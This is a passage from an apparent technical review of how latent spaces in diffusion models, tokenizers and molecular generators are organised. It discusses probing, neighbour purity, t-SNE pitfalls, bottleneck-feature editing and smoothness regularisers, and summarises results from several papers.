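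Another common test is linear probing. Researchers train a classifier that uses only weighted sums of the numbers in a code, and report its classification accuracy. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *AlignTok*, compared tokenizers with 32 numbers per position. VA-VAE trains its codes to match a vision model's features, while AlignTok adapts a pretrained vision model. The last column is for images generated without guidance, a technique that pushes each image more strongly towards its class.

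| Tokenizer | Linear probing accuracy | FID of reconstructions | FID of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 6.0% | 0.26 | 10.17 |
| VA-VAE, convolutional encoder | 23.0% | 0.28 | 7.79 |
| VA-VAE, transformer encoder | 33.6% | 0.37 | 8.21 |
| AlignTok | 35.1% | 0.26 | 4.05 |

The plain VAE and AlignTok reconstruct images equally well by this measure, but their probing accuracies differ almost six-fold. With 64 numbers per position, the gap was wider, at 5.1% for the plain VAE and 47.0% for AlignTok. A tokenizer can therefore reconstruct images well without arranging its codes by meaning.

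The codes in the two bottom rows have nearly the same probing accuracy, but the diffusion model trained on AlignTok's codes had half the FID of the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that AlignTok's codes are better organised in ways that class separation does not measure. The different training procedures could also have changed something unrelated to meaning.

ImageNet's labels hide differences within a class, but they can also be too fine. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a terrier whose nearest neighbour is a terrier of a similar breed counts as a failure. Some of the 95% of neighbours that do not match in Stable Diffusion's tokenizer could be near misses of this kind, though the examples of its neighbours in the interpolated FID study often showed something quite different.

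### A good probe does not imply good neighbours

Linear probing and neighbour purity can disagree because a probe can ignore most of the code, while distance depends on all of it. Suppose a code has 100 numbers. The first is −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, and the other 99 are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. A probe can classify every code correctly using only the first number. But the squared distance between two cats averages 198, with a standard deviation of about 28, and the average between a cat and a dog is only slightly higher, at 202. A cat's nearest neighbour is therefore almost as likely to be a dog as another cat.

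Beißwenger and colleagues measured both properties for four encoders, using the codes of all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each row is one encoder.

| Linear probing accuracy | Nearest neighbour has the same class | Nearest class average is the right one | Class members among the 100 codes nearest to the class average (at most 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.5% | 17% | 43% | 5 |
| 73.0% | 30% | 55% | 17 |
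| 77.0% | 65% | 73% | 39 |
| 77.9% | 61% | 73% | 37 |

Probing accuracy rises by only 4 points between the second and third rows, while purity more than doubles. In the first row, a probe finds the right class for nearly two thirds of the images, yet five out of six nearest neighbours belong to another class. Only 5 of the 100 codes closest to a class average come from that class. An image's code is still closest to its own class average 43% of the time, probably because averaging 50 codes cancels much of the variation unrelated to class.

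Probing accuracies can be compared only within one paper, because they depend on how researchers feed the latent code to the classifier. This is why these accuracies are so much higher than AlignTok's.

The two encoders with the purest neighbourhoods also had the most widely spaced codes. Their nearest neighbours were 1.6 times as far away as those of the encoder with 30% purity. "Nearest" in these studies means closest among the images in the dataset, and the closest image can still be far away. High purity doesn't show what the decoder produces between two neighbours, which interpolated FID assesses.

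### Eighty-six tokenizers

Zhong and colleagues asked which properties of a latent space make it easier for a diffusion model to learn. In June 2026 they reported on 86 tokenizers, all trained on ImageNet with a KL weight of $10^{-6}$ and divided into three families:

- 43 convolutional tokenizers with 32 numbers per position
- 22 convolutional tokenizers with 64 numbers per position
- 21 transformer tokenizers with 32 numbers per position

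Tokenizers within a family had the same architecture and code size and similar reconstruction quality, so differences in generation quality had to come mostly from how their codes were arranged. Zhong and colleagues trained diffusion models on each tokenizer's codes, using four different models for the largest family and one for the others.

Their version of neighbour purity, Latent Neighbor Consistency (LNC), is the share of each validation image's K nearest neighbours that have the same class label as the image. To focus on the object, they pooled only the parts of the code inside a foreground mask. Across the tokenizers, LNC increased almost linearly with linear probing accuracy, and computing it requires no training set or classifier.

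LNC is more lenient than the distance between two whole codes because the masks exclude the background and pooling probably removes much of the effect of the object's position in the frame.

Zhong and colleagues compared seven kinds of property with the FID of the generated images. The three best predictors included semantic neighbourhoods and spatial structure, measured by whether parts of the code within an object are more similar to each other than to parts of the background. In the largest family, a linear formula using only LNC and this spatial score predicted FID with an $R^2$ of 0.91, which means its typical error was about 30% of the spread in FID between tokenizers. They tried many pairs of measures, so some of this fit may be luck, but with 43 tokenizers and two predictors it can't be much. In the other two families, both properties remained good predictors on their own.

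The third strong predictor, which they call velocity irreducible variance, suggests why neighbourhoods might matter. During training, a denoiser sees a noisy code and has to estimate the direction that leads from noise to image. Many different pairs of noise and image pass through the same noisy code, so the best possible estimate is an average, and some error always remains. If each class is a Gaussian cloud with standard deviations $s_1,\dots,s_d$ along its principal directions, this leftover error is

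$$\frac{\pi}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}s_i$$

When a class's images lie closer together, less uncertainty remains about each one. The shape of the class also matters. In two dimensions, the standard deviations of a round class might be 1 and 1, which sum to 2, while those of an elongated class with the same total variance might be 1.4 and 0.2, which sum to only 1.6. The correlation between this measure and FID reached 0.87 ($R^2$ = 0.76).

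The formula contains no distances between classes, so a space of narrow classes that all overlapped would score well despite very poor neighbour purity. But engineers usually rescale codes to a fixed overall spread before training the diffusion model. Classes can then become narrower only if their centres move apart, which also tends to raise purity.

These results connect semantic neighbourhoods with ease of generation, but they do not show that tokenizers in general have such neighbourhoods. Of the 86 tokenizers, 65 were trained with an additional loss that pulled their codes towards a vision model's features, and only three were plain baselines. The collection had to be varied to reveal a correlation, but as a result it is unrepresentative of the tokenizers in older image generators.

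High purity does not guarantee good generation either. Lu and colleagues trained the same type of generator on several latent spaces to produce videos of scenes along a given camera path, and scored the results by FVD, a version of FID for video. On property videos, RAEv2's codes (93.2% purity) gave an FVD of 379, worse than the 259 for Stable Diffusion's tokenizer (5.1% purity). RAEv2 produced better single frames, with an FID of 31.4 against 36.4. Its spatial score was lower than that of Stable Diffusion's tokenizer, which fits the finding of Zhong and colleagues that both properties matter. The task also differs from theirs, since knowing an object's class helps little in keeping a room consistent as the camera moves.

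### Neighbouring molecules

In *How Molecular Generative Models Organize Molecular Identity*, Ortega-Ochoa, Vegge and colleagues (2026) tested both neighbourhoods and global order in three generators trained on the same collection of molecules. Molecules are easier to compare than images. HierVAE is a VAE. MolMiner builds a molecule piece by piece from a list of desired chemical properties, which serves as its latent point. GDSS is a diffusion model that starts from noise.

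They chose 30 or 60 centres in each latent space and drew 100,000 random points within 0.1 of each centre. They decoded every point and compared the molecules by Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of structural fragments two molecules share divided by the number that occur in at least one. If one molecule contains fragments a, b and c and the other b, c and d, the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

| Model | Median similarity, same neighbourhood | Median similarity, different neighbourhoods | Chance that a pair from the same neighbourhood is more similar | Variation explained by distance between centres |
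|---|---|---|---|---|
| HierVAE | 0.203 | 0.115 | 87% | 5% |
| MolMiner | 0.203 | 0.121 | 84% | 33% |
| GDSS | 0.083 | 0.080 | 53% | 0% |

In HierVAE and MolMiner, nearby points gave molecules that were related, but only loosely. A typical pair from the same neighbourhood shared only a fifth of its fragments.

The last column comes from a regression. For every pair of neighbourhoods, Ortega-Ochoa and colleagues compared the median similarity of their molecules with the Euclidean distance between their centres. In HierVAE, distance explained about 5% of the variation, and the angle between the centres explained no more. HierVAE thus resembles the example of the dogs, lorries and cats, in that its groups are sensible but their arrangement carries little information. One would expect this from a VAE, because its training allows very different long-range arrangements of the same data.

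MolMiner's 33% is higher mainly because of its design. Its latent coordinates are chemical properties, such as fat solubility, so distant points represent chemically different molecules by definition. The decoder must still produce molecules with the specified properties, and the result shows that it does.

The similarity score could also produce a low figure. Most unrelated molecules score around 0.1, so the score may not distinguish a distant neighbourhood from a very distant one. Ortega-Ochoa and colleagues repeated the analysis with another set of fragments, which gives unrelated molecules scores of nearly 0.4 and so leaves more room for scores to differ. The share explained by distance fell further, to 2% for HierVAE and 13% for MolMiner, so the limited room at the bottom of the score's range is probably not the main explanation.

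GDSS's sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so the starting point hardly determines the output, as in the tests on celebrity faces. 102,400 runs from one noise vector gave 102,348 different molecules. When the added noise was fixed, neighbouring points often gave exactly the same molecule, in patches with sharp borders. All three models had such patches.

MolMiner traced where the borders came from by recording the partial molecule at every construction step for a grid of latent points. The first few steps divided the grid into broad regions with different starting fragments, and later steps added finer borders within them. Crossing an early border changes the core of the molecule, while crossing a late one changes a detail. A point's distance to the nearest border doesn't show which kind it is.

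The study also shows that the measured overlap between neighbourhoods depends heavily on which outputs count as the same. For two neighbourhoods in GDSS, the overlap was less than 0.01% for exact molecules, 21% for chemical formulas, and 71% for the set of elements in each molecule.

### Colours in a GAN and a diffusion model

Colour can test global order without class labels, because people broadly agree that orange is closer to yellow than to blue. In *ColorwAI*, Schaerf, Alfarano and Postma (2024) trained a GAN (StyleGAN2) and a diffusion model on photographs of historical textiles. They labelled the main colour of 1,000 images from each model, using a palette of 19. For each colour, they then trained a linear classifier on the latent vectors to find a direction in which images take on more of that colour.

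One study compared colour directions by the angles between them. In StyleGAN2's 512-dimensional W space, the arrangement broadly matched human perception, with beige close to yellow, yellow to orange, and blue to green. In a diffusion model's bottleneck features, the closest pair was a shade of blue and the orange-yellow tones.

The diffusion model's directions still worked for editing. With one of the three methods tested, they produced the intended colour 25% of the time, compared with 24% for StyleGAN2. A latent space can therefore have a usable direction for every colour without placing similar colours in similar directions.

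The comparison is uneven. With 1,000 images and 19 colours, each colour had about 53 examples on average. That is a small sample for finding a direction in StyleGAN2's 512 dimensions, and smaller still relative to the 18,000 bottleneck activations, where many different directions separate the training images equally well. The odd similarities may partly reflect which of those directions the classifier happened to pick. Schaerf and colleagues also examined only one denoising step, at which the image's outline was already visible. In a separate essay, Schaerf suggests that the missing order may be due to the bottleneck's size and to its having a different set of features at every step.

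### Human judgements of images from nearby noise

Pettini, Bogler and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion*, wanted sets of images that differ in small, even steps, for experiments on vision and memory. They wrote prompts for 108 scenes, such as a fish in a coral reef, and generated 60 images of each with SDXL. For each scene they picked two fairly similar images and generated 200 more along the arc between their noise vectors, keeping the prompt unchanged. Using LPIPS, they chose ten images at roughly even distances from one end.

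After exclusions, 1,113 people judged these images in groups of three, choosing which of two was more like a reference image. The order that best fitted their choices agreed fairly well with the LPIPS order (rank correlation 0.73). In a memory test with another 240 people, images close together in the final order were also harder to tell apart.

The correlation of 0.73 is between people's judgements and LPIPS, not distance in noise space. Pettini and colleagues used LPIPS to select the ten images because equal steps along the arc did not give equal changes in appearance. They still saw occasional jumps even with 1,000 steps. With 1,000 steps between two independent SDXL noise vectors, each step is about 0.4 units long, or about 0.1% of the distance between the vectors.

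### Even steps that are uneven in CLIP space

Distance-correlation studies often use CLIP as an external measure of semantic similarity. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP's geometry with SDXL's. They held the noise fixed and moved the text vector in even steps from one concept to another, such as from "person" to "old person". They generated an image at each step and computed its CLIP features. The images seemed to change smoothly, but their path through CLIP space was far from straight.

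Over 700 such paths, the direct distance between the two ends was only 17% of the length of the path through CLIP space. The cosine of the angle between one step and the next averaged −0.47. It would be 1 on a straight path, and close to 1 even on a strongly curved path if the steps were small.

Skierś and colleagues conclude that steps of equal size for the diffusion model are unequal for CLIP, and describe the path as strongly curved. The negative cosine suggests a slightly different interpretation. If each image's CLIP features were a slowly moving average plus independent random scatter much larger than the movement per step, the average cosine would be −0.5, which is close to the observed value. Much of what CLIP registers between neighbouring images is therefore probably small incidental change that the next step undoes, which makes the gradual change from young to old hard to see.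 A study that correlates latent distance with CLIP distance over short steps would mostly measure this scatter.

These steps were in the space of text inputs, so the result does not describe distances between noise vectors, but it does show that a weak correlation can come from the measure used. Direction also matters in this space. For five concepts, Skierś and colleagues shifted a word's vector by the same Euclidean distance in a random direction and in a direction found by their method. The second shift changed the image about three times as much, as measured by DreamSim.

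### Why t-SNE plots are weak evidence

Many papers support the claim that a latent space is semantic with a coloured scatter plot in which each class forms its own island. These plots usually come from t-SNE, a method for drawing points from a high-dimensional space on a plane. For each point $x_i$, it turns the distances to all other points into weights:

$$p_{j|i}\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

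The method then moves the points on the plane until nearby points there have similar weights. It chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user sets in advance.

This choice removes information about distance. If one cluster is ten times as wide as another, its points get a $\sigma_i$ about ten times as large, so the two clusters appear similar in size on the plot. An isolated code also gets neighbours, however far away they are. The weights between clusters are almost zero whether the clusters are far apart or very far apart, so the gaps between them on the plot mean little. A t-SNE plot of the six pictures could put the dogs next to the cats.

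Random noise vectors are nearly equidistant, and a two-dimensional plot also cannot preserve this for more than a few of them. At most three points on a plane can be equally far from each other, compared with 16,385 points in 16,384 dimensions. The plot therefore has to place some pairs much farther apart than others. At low perplexity, a setting that limits how many neighbours t-SNE considers for each point, it can show clusters in pure noise.

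The choice of data can also make classes look better separated in a plot. If a figure shows only ten of ImageNet's thousand classes, a random neighbour has the right colour about 10% of the time instead of 0.1%, and the classes that would have been confused may be missing. Ortega-Ochoa and colleagues avoided dimensionality reduction because it introduces distortions. They instead plotted flat slices through the latent space, which preserve distances but show only a tiny part of the space.

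Some researchers also compute scores from a t-SNE plot. Zhong and colleagues tested one such method, which measures how evenly the projected codes fill the plane. It predicted generation quality only weakly, and much less well than counting neighbours in the original space. The projection may not be the cause, because evenness and semantic order are different properties. But the neighbour count uses the same codes and labels as the coloured plot, and researchers can compare the result with chance.

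## Bottleneck features and separate semantic codes in diffusion models

Image editing gives another kind of evidence about latent spaces. A researcher finds a displacement that makes one face smile, adds it to the latent points of other faces, and checks whether they smile too. If they do, the space is organised by meaning along that direction. Without such order, the same displacement might darken one face and garble another. This evidence covers only the directions that someone has tried, and it does not show whether two points a given distance apart have similar outputs.

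Kwon and colleagues explain that adjusting a diffusion model's initial noise until the image fits a text description tends to distort the picture or change the wrong thing. They found that editing the U-Net's bottleneck features works much better.

### Shifting the bottleneck

Kwon and colleagues edited the features of pretrained U-Nets at the eighth layer, leaving the weights unchanged. This layer is the bottleneck, and no skip connection feeds into it directly. The same edit hardly changed the picture at layers 1 to 6, worked at layers 7 and 9 but was hard to tune, and left severe artefacts at later layers.

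Their method edits a photograph as follows:

1. DDIM inversion turns the photograph into an initial noise vector.
2. At each early sampling step, a small helper network takes the bottleneck features $h_t$ and outputs a shift $\Delta h_t$.
3. The U-Net estimates the noise twice, once with the shift and once without it.
4. The sampler uses the shifted estimate for its guess at the finished image, and the original estimate for the noise that it mixes back in:

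$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0(h_t+\Delta h_t)+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon(h_t)$$

The step number counts down from 1,000, and the shifting stops partway, at step 513 for a smile and at step 321 for a portrait in the style of Frida Kahlo, which needs a bigger change. The helper network is trained so that the change in the image's CLIP features points the same way as the change from the text "face" to "smiling face", and a second loss term penalises unnecessary changes to the picture.

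If the sampler used the shifted estimate in both places, the two effects would nearly cancel, because a higher noise estimate lowers the guess at the image and raises the noise mixed back in. From Kwon and colleagues' formula, the share of the shift that survives one step, compared with the method above, is

$$1-\sqrt{1-\frac{\beta_t}{1-\alpha_t}}$$

where $\beta_t=1-\alpha_t/\alpha_{t-1}$ measures how much noise the step covers. In a common schedule with 1,000 steps, $\beta_t$ reaches 0.02 and about 1% of the shift survives at the noisy end. With 40 steps, each covers 25 of the original ones, and about 22% survives.

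This may explain a disagreement between later studies. Haas and colleagues shifted both places and still got good edits, and they say the asymmetric version only amplifies the effect. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) reports that shifting both makes a negligible difference. The outcome should depend on the number of steps and the size of the shift.

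### One shift, many images

Kwon and colleagues optimised a shift in the bottleneck features to make the face in one photograph smile. Adding the same shift to the bottleneck features of other photographs made those faces smile too. When they repeated this with the U-Net's output, the noise estimate, the other images were distorted. Larger multiples of the bottleneck shift strengthened the smile, and negative multiples weakened it, although training had never covered that direction. Adding the shifts for several attributes together changed all those attributes at once.

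They also ran a small perturbation test that bears more directly on nearness. When they moved the bottleneck features in a random direction by the same length as the smile shift, the images stayed realistic and changed little. At three times that length, the images were still realistic but visibly different. Random shifts of the noise estimate, as long as its own smile shift, severely distorted the images. Small steps in bottleneck features therefore seem to keep images realistic and similar in any direction, at least for the models they tried.

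The same test shows why distance in this space is a poor guide to meaning. The smile shift and the random shift move the original point equally far, but the smile shift produces a smiling face, while the random shift leaves the face almost unchanged.

The shifts were also fairly consistent across sampling steps. A single shift, averaged over 20 images and all editing steps, gave almost the same result as separate shifts for each image and step, apart from slight differences in details such as hair. Agreement was weaker for changes that take the image outside the training data, such as turning a photograph into a Pixar character. The shifts for individual steps also moved further from the average as sampling went on.

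Most of this evidence is example pictures, with no count of how often a shift failed on a new image. In most of the experiments, the helper network computed a separate shift for each image, so the edits weren't strictly one displacement applied everywhere. For ordinary attributes of faces and churches, however, a single averaged shift also worked across images. Kwon and colleagues also asked 80 people to compare their edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. People preferred the bottleneck edits 95% of the time for ordinary changes to faces, 63% for styles absent from the training data and 77% for churches. These figures measure the quality of the edits, which could have causes other than a well-ordered space.

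### Directions without labels

A direction found with CLIP might get its meaning from CLIP. Haas and colleagues tested this by looking for directions without specifying an attribute. They generated many faces, recorded the bottleneck features at every step, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the features vary most. Several of these directions each changed one recognisable attribute, such as pose, age, gender or smile. Random steps of the same length caused only minor changes, and longer ones degraded the image.

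Principal components describe variation across many images, so they mostly gave global changes. To find local changes, Haas and colleagues took a single face and computed which small shifts of its bottleneck features changed the U-Net's noise estimate most. Some of these shifts closed the eyes, opened the mouth or raised the eyebrows, and they had similar effects on other faces.

They also compared the bottleneck features with the initial noise of the same model. In each space, they averaged the difference between faces with and without a smile. A few labelled examples were enough to find a usable smile direction in the bottleneck features, whereas a similar result in the initial noise took more than 200. The attribute is therefore present in both spaces, but much easier to find in the bottleneck.

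Many of the directions changed more than one attribute. Haas and colleagues edited 100 faces along each direction, repeated this ten times, and used CLIP to score the changes. The direction for glasses changed the glasses score by 0.32 and the age score by 0.68, so it mainly made people older. This probably reflects the training photographs, in which people with glasses tend to be older. To separate two directions $v_1$ and $v_2$, they subtracted their overlap:

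$$v_1'=v_1-\frac{v_1\cdot v_2}{\|v_2\|^2}\,v_2$$

After its overlap with the other attributes was removed, the glasses direction changed the glasses score by 0.38 and the age score by 0.13, but its effect on the hat score rose from 0.14 to 0.36. Without this correction, a face with glasses lies closer to older faces than its appearance justifies.

The method worked less well on less uniform pictures, such as churches and bedrooms, where the principal directions were harder to interpret. Someone also has to look at the edited images to decide what each direction does, which *SCALEX* (2025) identifies as an obstacle to large-scale analysis.

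### Using bottleneck distance in the noisy state

If small distances between bottleneck features track meaning, they can show which changes to a partly denoised state $x_t$ matter. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) used this idea to measure a small step in $x_t$ by how far it moved the bottleneck features, a measure called the pullback metric. Among steps of equal Euclidean length, they looked for the one that moved the features most, then the one at right angles to it that moved them most, and so on.

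In pictures of faces and dogs, steps in these directions changed recognisable attributes, while random steps seriously degraded the pictures. Steps at the start of sampling changed coarse features such as hair colour and length, and steps halfway through changed make-up, wrinkles and facial expression.

Park and colleagues compared the strongest directions across 100 noise vectors and found close matches, much closer than those between random directions. They averaged matching directions and used the average to make the same change in different images, such as rotating the head. This worked at the start of sampling. Later, the model responded to many directions about equally, and a shared set was hard to define.

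They also measured how much the set of sensitive directions turned along a path between two images. Over 50 pairs, the average total was 10.29 for a straight line, 7.69 for an arc and 5.98 for a path built to follow the geometry of the bottleneck features. The last path is made by carrying a direction along with as little turning as possible, which explains part of its lower total. The difference between the line and the arc is more informative, and it fits the finding that straight lines leave the shell where noise vectors lie. However, the measure tracks the model's sensitivity, so a path can have a low total even if the images along it change subject.

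The results were weaker in Stable Diffusion, where Park and colleagues found fewer meaningful directions. A few of these caused abrupt changes, and each text prompt had its own set of shared directions. In a follow-up later that year, Park and colleagues found that similar prompts had similar sets, and that the sensitive directions of different images grew further apart as sampling went on. The sensitive directions were similar across time steps in models trained on faces or flowers, but not in a model trained on ImageNet. Most of the evidence for a well-organized bottleneck space therefore comes from datasets in which every picture shows the same kind of thing in roughly the same position.

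### A separate code for content

Unlike the bottleneck features, the 512-number content code of a diffusion autoencoder is trained to summarise an image. To encode a photograph, Preechakul and colleagues compute this code, then run DDIM backwards with it as an extra input to get the noise.

Preechakul and colleagues measured how well the two parts reconstruct images, training on one set of faces and testing on 30,000 faces from another, at 128×128 pixels. With both parts, the LPIPS distance between the original and the reconstruction was 0.011. With the 512 numbers and fresh random noise, it was 0.073. That is close to the 0.063 of an ordinary DDIM, which uses 49,152 numbers of inverted noise, and well below the 0.168 of StyleGAN2 with a 512-number code.

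To interpolate between two faces, Preechakul and colleagues moved in a straight line between the content codes and along an arc between the noise vectors. Head pose, background and facial features changed gradually. With an ordinary DDIM, the images in between kept the overall composition and background colours but resembled neither person. Preechakul and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which still depends heavily on the photograph's pixel values after inversion. StyleGAN2 gave smooth sequences, but the first and last images didn't look like the original photographs. Preechakul and colleagues also measured the perceptual change over steps of 0.0001 of the path for 200 pairs of faces, and it was significantly smaller for their model than for DDIM. This estimates stretch at a much finer scale than a strip of pictures can show, but only along paths between encoded faces.

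To test whether the codes captured attributes, they trained linear classifiers on the codes of labelled faces. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The average over 40 attributes was 0.925 for the content code and 0.891 for StyleGAN's code. They then edited faces by moving the content code in the direction that a classifier used, leaving the noise unchanged.

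In the table below, identity is the similarity between a face-recognition network's features before and after the edit. FID compares the edited faces with real faces that have the attribute. The "unedited" column gives the FID of real faces without the attribute.

| Edit | Identity, diffusion autoencoder | Identity, StyleGAN | FID, unedited | FID, diffusion autoencoder | FID, StyleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
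| Male | 0.62 | 0.42 | 95.8 | 52.9 | 42.9 |
| Smiling | 0.82 | 0.79 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 18.5 |
| Wavy hair | 0.98 | 0.85 | 25.0 | 20.8 | 27.1 |
| Young | 0.89 | 0.70 | 36.8 | 20.7 | 31.2 |

The diffusion autoencoder preserved identity better than StyleGAN in every row, partly because StyleGAN has difficulty reproducing a given photograph even before any edit. Faces that StyleGAN edited to smile were further from real smiling faces than unedited, unsmiling faces were, which suggests that the inversion increased this distance more than the edit reduced it. The diffusion autoencoder's wavy-hair edit moved the faces only a small part of the way towards the target, so its high identity score partly reflects how little the faces changed.

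*Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) likewise describes directions in this code that have the same effect across images, for hairstyle and many facial attributes. These results are good evidence of order along particular directions, but neighbourhoods are less well tested. To check for copying, Preechakul and colleagues looked up the training faces with the nearest codes to some generated faces and found no close resemblance, so even the nearest code in the dataset can belong to a noticeably different face. They also warn that the codes of unusual inputs may be unsuitable for interpolation. For example, a face shifted to one side still reconstructs well, but its noise no longer looks Gaussian.

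### What bottleneck distance leaves out

Two images can have similar bottleneck features and still look different because of the skip connections. Kwon and colleagues found that their edits seldom changed the overall style or objects at the edge of the picture. *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024) used this division to put the content of one image into another by combining their bottleneck features.

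The U-Net also computes its bottleneck features afresh from each noisy state, so generation doesn't start from them. In a 50-step run of a 256×256 face model, the features from all steps total 50×32,768 = 1,638,400 numbers, over eight times the number of pixel values in the image. Most points in this space don't correspond to any run of the sampler. The distance between two images' bottleneck features also depends on the step at which one compares them.

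Even within one denoising step, images of the same class may not form a single group. Kwon and colleagues found that the bottleneck features of an ImageNet model were not grouped by class. A single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange had different features, so the researchers had to collect similar pictures before they could find an editing direction. A shift that adds a smile can therefore work on nearly all portraits, even though the class "orange" has no single location in the feature space.

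More recent results are mixed. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), bottleneck features of paintings formed well-separated clusters by artist at each of four time steps, from 0 to 50. If those steps are counted on the usual scale of 1,000, even the noisiest images were almost clean, so the test provides little evidence about the early steps of generation, when content forms. *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies* found that features in Stable Diffusion's U-Nets are more alike at similar positions in the frame, even when the images show different things. The effect is strongest in the lower blocks. A high cosine similarity can therefore reflect a shared position. The study also found abnormally large features, which could dominate a Euclidean distance.

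### Transformers

Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, so no single layer is the obvious place to look for content. FLUX.1 has 57 transformer blocks. For a 1024×1024 image, each block holds 4,096 positions with 3,072 numbers per position, or about 12.6 million numbers, 48 times as many as in the code the model generates. Kwon and colleagues searched the layers of a U-Net and found one good candidate at its narrowest point, but there is no reason to expect this result to carry over to transformers. Work on h-space still uses U-Nets. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), for example, edits images with Kwon and colleagues' asymmetric method.

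Yan and colleagues (2025) studied a prompt direction in the initial noise, which doesn't need a bottleneck, and used it in FLUX.1. This direction depends on the prompt and the initial noise, unlike the fixed displacement for a smile.

Many researchers now build semantic structure into the code that the transformer generates. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) replaces the usual tokenizer's codes with features from a pretrained vision model. It argues that when classes are well separated, the denoiser has to move noisy codes of the same class in similar directions and codes of different classes in clearly different ones. When classes are tangled together, these directions overlap, so training is harder and sampling needs more steps. A code with well-separated classes can have the semantic neighbourhoods that Stable Diffusion's tokenizer lacks. However, the transformer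 still starts from Gaussian noise, and well-ordered codes do not by themselves make nearby noise vectors produce similar images.

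## Experiments that train a latent space to be smooth or semantic

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing existing latent spaces. These spaces usually differ in architecture, training data and code size as well as in how they are arranged, so a difference between their outputs can have several causes. Training experiments give stronger causal evidence because researchers train the same model with and without one extra constraint and measure how its neighbourhoods change.

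These experiments have weaknesses too. A constraint can change several properties at once, and studies often report a score similar to the one they trained the model to improve. Changes in other measures are therefore more informative than an improvement in that score.

### Smoothing the noise space of Stable Diffusion

In *Smooth Diffusion*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 so that equal steps in the initial noise would change the image by equal amounts. They had noticed that interpolations between two photographs could turn into cartoons halfway or pass through grassland that appears in neither photograph.

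The obvious penalty would compare a change in the noise with the change in the finished image. But a diffusion model trains on one noise level at a time, so the full sampling run isn't available during training. Guo and colleagues therefore constrain a single step. At step $t$ the model turns the noisy code $x_t$ into a guess at the finished code. Let $J$ be the matrix of partial derivatives of this guess with respect to the noise $\epsilon$ in $x_t$, and let $v$ be a random direction of length 1 in the finished code. The extra loss is

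$$\left(\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\|J^\top v\|-a\right)^2$$

where $a$ is a running average of the first term. The loss is smallest when the stretch is the same in every direction and at every point, so it penalises both sudden changes and directions in which the output hardly responds. Computing it requires only the gradient of a dot product, not the full matrix $J$.

Guo and colleagues argue that if each step is smooth, the whole run will be smooth too. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because the stretching from each step multiplies. Fifty steps that each lengthened distances by 10% would lengthen them 117-fold in total.

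To measure the result, they took 500 captions from a standard dataset of photographs. For each caption, they drew two noise vectors, placed nine evenly spaced vectors between them, and generated an image from each of the eleven vectors. They computed the pixel distance between each pair of adjacent images and took the standard deviation of the ten distances. The interpolation score is the average of these standard deviations over the 500 captions. A score of zero means that, for each caption, every step changed the pixels by the same amount.

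| Version | Interpolation score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38.63 | 12.70 |
| Smoothing weight 0.1 | 24.23 | 12.15 |
| Smoothing weight 1 | 16.54 | 12.11 |
| Smoothing weight 10 | 11.51 | 17.44 |
| Smoothing weight 1, whole denoiser retrained | 11.52 | 27.27 |

In the three middle rows, only a small add-on to the denoiser was trained. The 625,000 fine-tuning images were selected for their looks, which could explain part of the difference from the original model. But that can't explain why the score kept falling as the smoothing weight rose, so the regulariser is very likely the main cause.

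A perfectly even map from noise to code could not generate images. The noise and the code in Stable Diffusion have the same number of dimensions, and a smooth map between two such spaces that stretches every direction equally at every point can only rotate, reflect, shift and rescale. It would therefore turn Gaussian noise into Gaussian noise. Training can approach evenness only by giving up some accuracy, which fits the jump in FID at weight 10.

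Training also cannot remove the borders between kinds of image. In the earlier example with two equal groups, if the ambiguous share of images rose from 2.3% to 10%, some noise vectors from different groups would still be within 0.25 units of each other, compared with 0.057 at 2.3%.

Reconstructing photographs tests smoothness more locally, because the small errors of DDIM inversion do little harm if nearby noise vectors give similar images. On 500 photographs, smoothing reduced the LPIPS distance between each photograph and its reconstruction from 0.539 to 0.433. With a more accurate inversion method, the two models were almost equal, at 0.166 and 0.164. Smoothing seems to make the model more tolerant of small errors in the noise, although a distance of 0.433 still indicates a poor reconstruction.

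### Equal stretch in the bottleneck features

In *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Hahm, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured change in the denoiser's bottleneck features instead of the image code. They fine-tuned several models so that equal distances between noise vectors would become equal distances between bottleneck features. They chose these features because distances between them should reflect differences in meaning better than distances between pixels do.

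Let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the squared stretches along the principal directions at a point. Their loss is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i s_i^2\right]}{\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i s_i\right]\right)^2}$$

With two directions stretched equally, the loss is 0.5. With squared stretches of 1 and 9, it is (1 + 81)/100 = 0.82. Shrinking all the stretches by the same factor doesn't change the loss, so the model can lower it only by making the stretches more equal. Because noise vectors lie on a thin shell, the method measures distance along a sphere. It applies the loss only to the noisier half of the steps, where the shell is a good approximation.

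The table uses the original definition of perceptual path length, which is the average LPIPS change over a tiny step, scaled by the step size. Lower is better for both measures.

| Training images and model | Path length before | Path length after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 126 | 101 | 10.19 | 10.50 |
| Churches, pixels | 2,028 | 1,559 | 10.56 | 12.10 |
| Bedrooms, pixels | 4,515 | 3,809 | 11.95 | 12.02 |
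| Celebrity faces, pixels | 648 | 455 | 15.89 | 16.18 |
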